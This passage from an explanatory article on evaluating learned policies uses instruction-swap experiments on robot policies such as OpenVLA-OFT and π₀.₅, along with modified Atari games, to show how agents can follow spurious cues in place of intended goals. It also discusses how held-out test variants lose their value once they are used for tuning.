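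*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* puts the two cues in conflict. The researchers kept each scene as it was, replaced its instruction with that of another task possible in the same scene, and checked which task the robot completed. They also degraded the instruction in steps, from the original sentence to gibberish and then to nothing. They ran 21,350 episodes with the policy OpenVLA-OFT and 5,400 with π₀.₅.

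| Suite | Measurement | OpenVLA-OFT | π₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Completes the swapped-in task | 97% | 97% |
| Goal | Completes the instructed task when the instruction is unreadable | 10–13% | 7–12% |
| Object | Completes the swapped-in task | 0–1% | 28% |
| Object | Completes the scene's usual task despite the swap | 97–100% | 30% |
| Object | Succeeds when the instruction is unreadable | 97–100% | 62–72% |
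| Spatial | Succeeds when the instruction is unreadable | 61–64% | 76–79% |

The second row is a base rate, because both policies fall back on a default task when they can't read the instruction. The 97% in the first row is far higher, so both policies do follow instructions there. In the Object suite, where each arrangement of objects belongs to one task, OpenVLA-OFT ignored the swapped instruction almost completely. A single OpenVLA-OFT policy trained on all four suites obeyed 98% of swapped instructions in the Goal suite and none in the Object suite, so the contrast doesn't come from using a different trained network for each suite.

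The results for π₀.₅ in the Object suite are harder to interpret because it completed neither task in 42% of the episodes. A tester who recorded only whether it completed the instructed task would have seen it fail in 72% of them and might have attributed every failure to the scene, although the robot carried out the scene's usual task in fewer than half of those failures.

The same work also shows how an average can mislead, in an experiment without robots. Six models that handle images and text had to estimate the position of a marker on a ruler from a picture and a sentence that slightly disagreed. The researchers calculated how much weight each model gave the picture. Between 39% and 78% of the answers, depending on the model, copied the middle of the range stated in the sentence. A model with a weight of 0.3 therefore follows the text on most trials and the picture on the rest, instead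 of combining the two cues each time. A designer should look at individual episodes as well as the average.

### When the instruction is the shortcut

A policy can respond to its instructions and still be unsound, because the instruction can itself be the misleading cue. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found this in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, where they tested six robot policies and recorded where the robot's gripper first closed as well as whether each attempt succeeded.

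The first variant swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but left the instruction unchanged. Five of the policies closed the gripper almost exclusively at the spot where the requested object had been in training, which now held something else. The sixth, π₀.₅, usually did so too, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

This result has two explanations, because either the familiar scene or the familiar instruction could have led the policy to the old spot. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a second variant that kept the scene but changed the instruction to name another object in it. Three kinds of policy should then go to different places. A policy that follows the scene should go where the scene's usual task requires. A policy that has learned a place for each instruction should go where the newly named object was in its own training scenes. A policy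 that looks for the object should go where the object is now.

OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went to the scene's usual place. π₀, π₀-FAST and, in most episodes, π₀.₅ went to where the requested object had been during training. These last three had associated each instruction with a location, much as the mouse associates cheese with the corner. Their behavior does change with the instruction, so a tester who checked only for that would have passed them.

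Zhang and colleagues then tested the two ways an instruction can affect the arm in π₀.₅. It can influence how the network processes the image, which helps the arm find the named object, or it can act on the arm's movements directly. When they blocked the first route, reaches to moved objects fell from 29 in 200 episodes to none. (The 29 comes from a stricter count than the 42.) When they blocked the second route instead, reaches rose to 64. In the original scenes, blocking the second route made almost no difference, with 199 reaches in 200 episodes.

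So π₀.₅ can find a moved object, but a learned habit usually overrides this ability. The researchers strengthened the ability and suppressed the habit at run time, without retraining the policy. On the full Object suite with moved objects, its success rate rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. For the milk, the unmodified policy never reached the moved object in 50 episodes, and the modified one reached it in 46.

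For other objects, the ability seems to be missing. The network's attention hardly distinguished the barbecue sauce from other objects when the instruction named it, and neither adjustment helped the arm reach it. The failures with milk and with barbecue sauce look the same in the arm's behavior. A failed variant therefore shows which cue the agent followed, but not whether it could have pursued the intended goal. Similarly, the maze network often ran past the cheese while 11 of its channels tracked it.

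### Failures with another cause

A held-out variant may change something besides the cue. When Zhang and colleagues swapped two objects, the old spot held another object, so the arm might have gone there partly because there was something to grasp. They also ran tests that left the old spot empty, and most of the policies still rarely reached an object that had moved more than 20 centimetres. Differences between versions of a game can cause the same problem. A commenter on interpretability work from 2021 noted that it involved two different versions of CoinRun.

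An agent can also reach the goal for the wrong reason. In two of Zhang and colleagues' five tasks, the moved object landed on a spot that another training task had used, so a policy that only remembered places might have reached it anyway. Excluding those cases reduced the number of successes from 42 to 29, so nearly a third of the apparent successes could have been accidental.

A third possibility is that the agent has lost a skill it needs. Blüml and colleagues try to rule this out by choosing variants that are no harder than the original game. For each of 15 Atari games, people practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, then played both versions for 15 minutes each. Human scores rose on 13 of the 15 variants, while IMPALA, the most robust of the ordinary agents, lost more than half of its performance on ten. However, participants always played the variant last, so some of their improvement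 may have come from practice, which the agents didn't get.

A variant that is easy for people can still be impossible for a particular kind of learner. In Kangaroo, the player earns points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching a baby kangaroo. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts, the human average rose from 2,344 to 12,200, while the PPO agent's score fell from 1,838 to 0. But an agent trained on the variant also scored 0, as did random play, so the share kept is undefined (zero divided by zero). Without monkeys to punch, the agent apparently never found a reward to learn from.

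The same example shows that an agent can score low without relying on a spurious cue. Punching monkeys earns points in the original game, so an agent that keeps punching them is doing what it is rewarded for. A designer who dislikes this would need to rewrite the reward. Similarly, removing the enemies from Seaquest removes the points for shooting them, and the PPO agent's score there dropped from 1,836 to 0.

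A change of colour can stop an agent from recognising objects. In Boxing, Blüml and colleagues turned the agent's fighter red, and the PPO agent's score fell from 99 to −1. A version that received masks showing where the objects were, instead of raw pixels, scored 96 with and without the change. The task was no harder and the goal was the same, so the pixel-based agent had probably stopped recognising its own fighter, which is a capability failure.

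Recording intermediate steps helps separate these cases. The table shows how often each policy's gripper first closed on the right object, and how often the policy completed the task, when researchers moved the objects in two LIBERO-PRO suites.

| Policy | Object: right object | Object: task done | Spatial: right object | Spatial: task done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.2% | 0.6% | 85.4% | 27.6% |
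| SmolVLA | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.8% | 0.0% |
| TurboVLA | 0.8% | 0.2% | 71.2% | 16.2% |
| π₀-FAST | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.0% | 29.0% |
| π₀ | 0.0% | 0.2% | 90.0% | 8.4% |
| π₀.₅ | 22.0% | 16.6% | 90.0% | 45.2% |

SmolVLA completed no tasks in either suite. In the Object suite it never went to the right object, but in the Spatial suite it did so nearly nine times in ten and failed afterwards. It may have dropped the bowl, which would be a lack of skill, or carried it to a place learned in training, which would point to another misleading cue. To distinguish the two, the designer would also have to record where the bowl ended up.

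### What a pass covers

If an agent collects the coin in all 200 levels drawn from a held-out variant of the generator, a standard rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that it would fail in fewer than about 3/200, or 1.5%, of levels from that variant. The calculation doesn't apply to other kinds of level, such as one with a coin of another colour.

Even for a single cue, the result can depend on the size of the change. When Zhang and colleagues moved objects by less than 20 centimetres, π₀.₅ reached all of them. It reached 55% of those moved by 20 to 30 centimetres and 24% of those moved further. A tester who had tried only the short distances would have concluded that the policy looks for the object. The researchers suggest that seeing nearby objects, particularly through its wrist camera, lets the robot adjust a movement towards the old place but doesn't redirect it to a new one.

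Two cues can also substitute for each other, like the clock and the clouds in Sonic, so an agent may pass a separate test for each and still fail when both change. Variants that break several suspected cues at once are therefore a useful supplement to variants that change a single factor.

A pass can also show that a policy does not depend on a cue that looked dangerous. In the instruction-swap study, the researchers painted a coloured square in the corner of the camera image in every training frame. Each of the Goal suite's ten tasks had its own colour, so the square leaked the task completely, and a fitted probe would have detected this. When the instruction conflicted with the square, the trained policy still completed the instructed task in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for a policy trained without squares. Removing the square or changing its colour shifted each result by at most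 5 percentage points.

According to the researchers, the network had nothing to gain from learning about the square because it could already use instructions before this training began. The result therefore applies only to learners that start with a similar ability. A network trained from scratch on the same images might well have learned the colours instead.

### Variants that stop being held out

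Once a designer uses a variant to improve an agent, the agent's score on it no longer measures the same thing. This is true whether the designer adds the moved coins to the training levels or only uses the variant to choose between agents. Suppose twenty versions of an agent would each succeed half the time in the long run, and the designer tests each on 100 levels. The highest of the twenty scores will average about 59% by luck alone, but the version that got it will still succeed only about half the time on new levels.

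Zhang and colleagues disclose a mild case of this. They chose how strongly to adjust the two routes in π₀.₅ using 11 development tasks, including versions with moved objects, and ten starting positions of the scene that are also among the 50 in the main evaluation. Because they set only two numbers, this overlap is unlikely to account for much of the rise from 16.6% to 40.8%, but evaluating on new starting positions would have ruled this out.

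The problem grows when a whole field shares the same variants. Blüml and colleagues expect that agents may overfit to their modified games as the collection becomes popular. They hope that an agent trained only on the original game will probably have learned the intended task if it can handle enough different variants. That seems reasonable as long as researchers don't choose their methods by the scores on those variants. A designer can leave at least one variant unused until the agent is finished, test the agent on it once, and build a new variant if the agent fails and needs more training.
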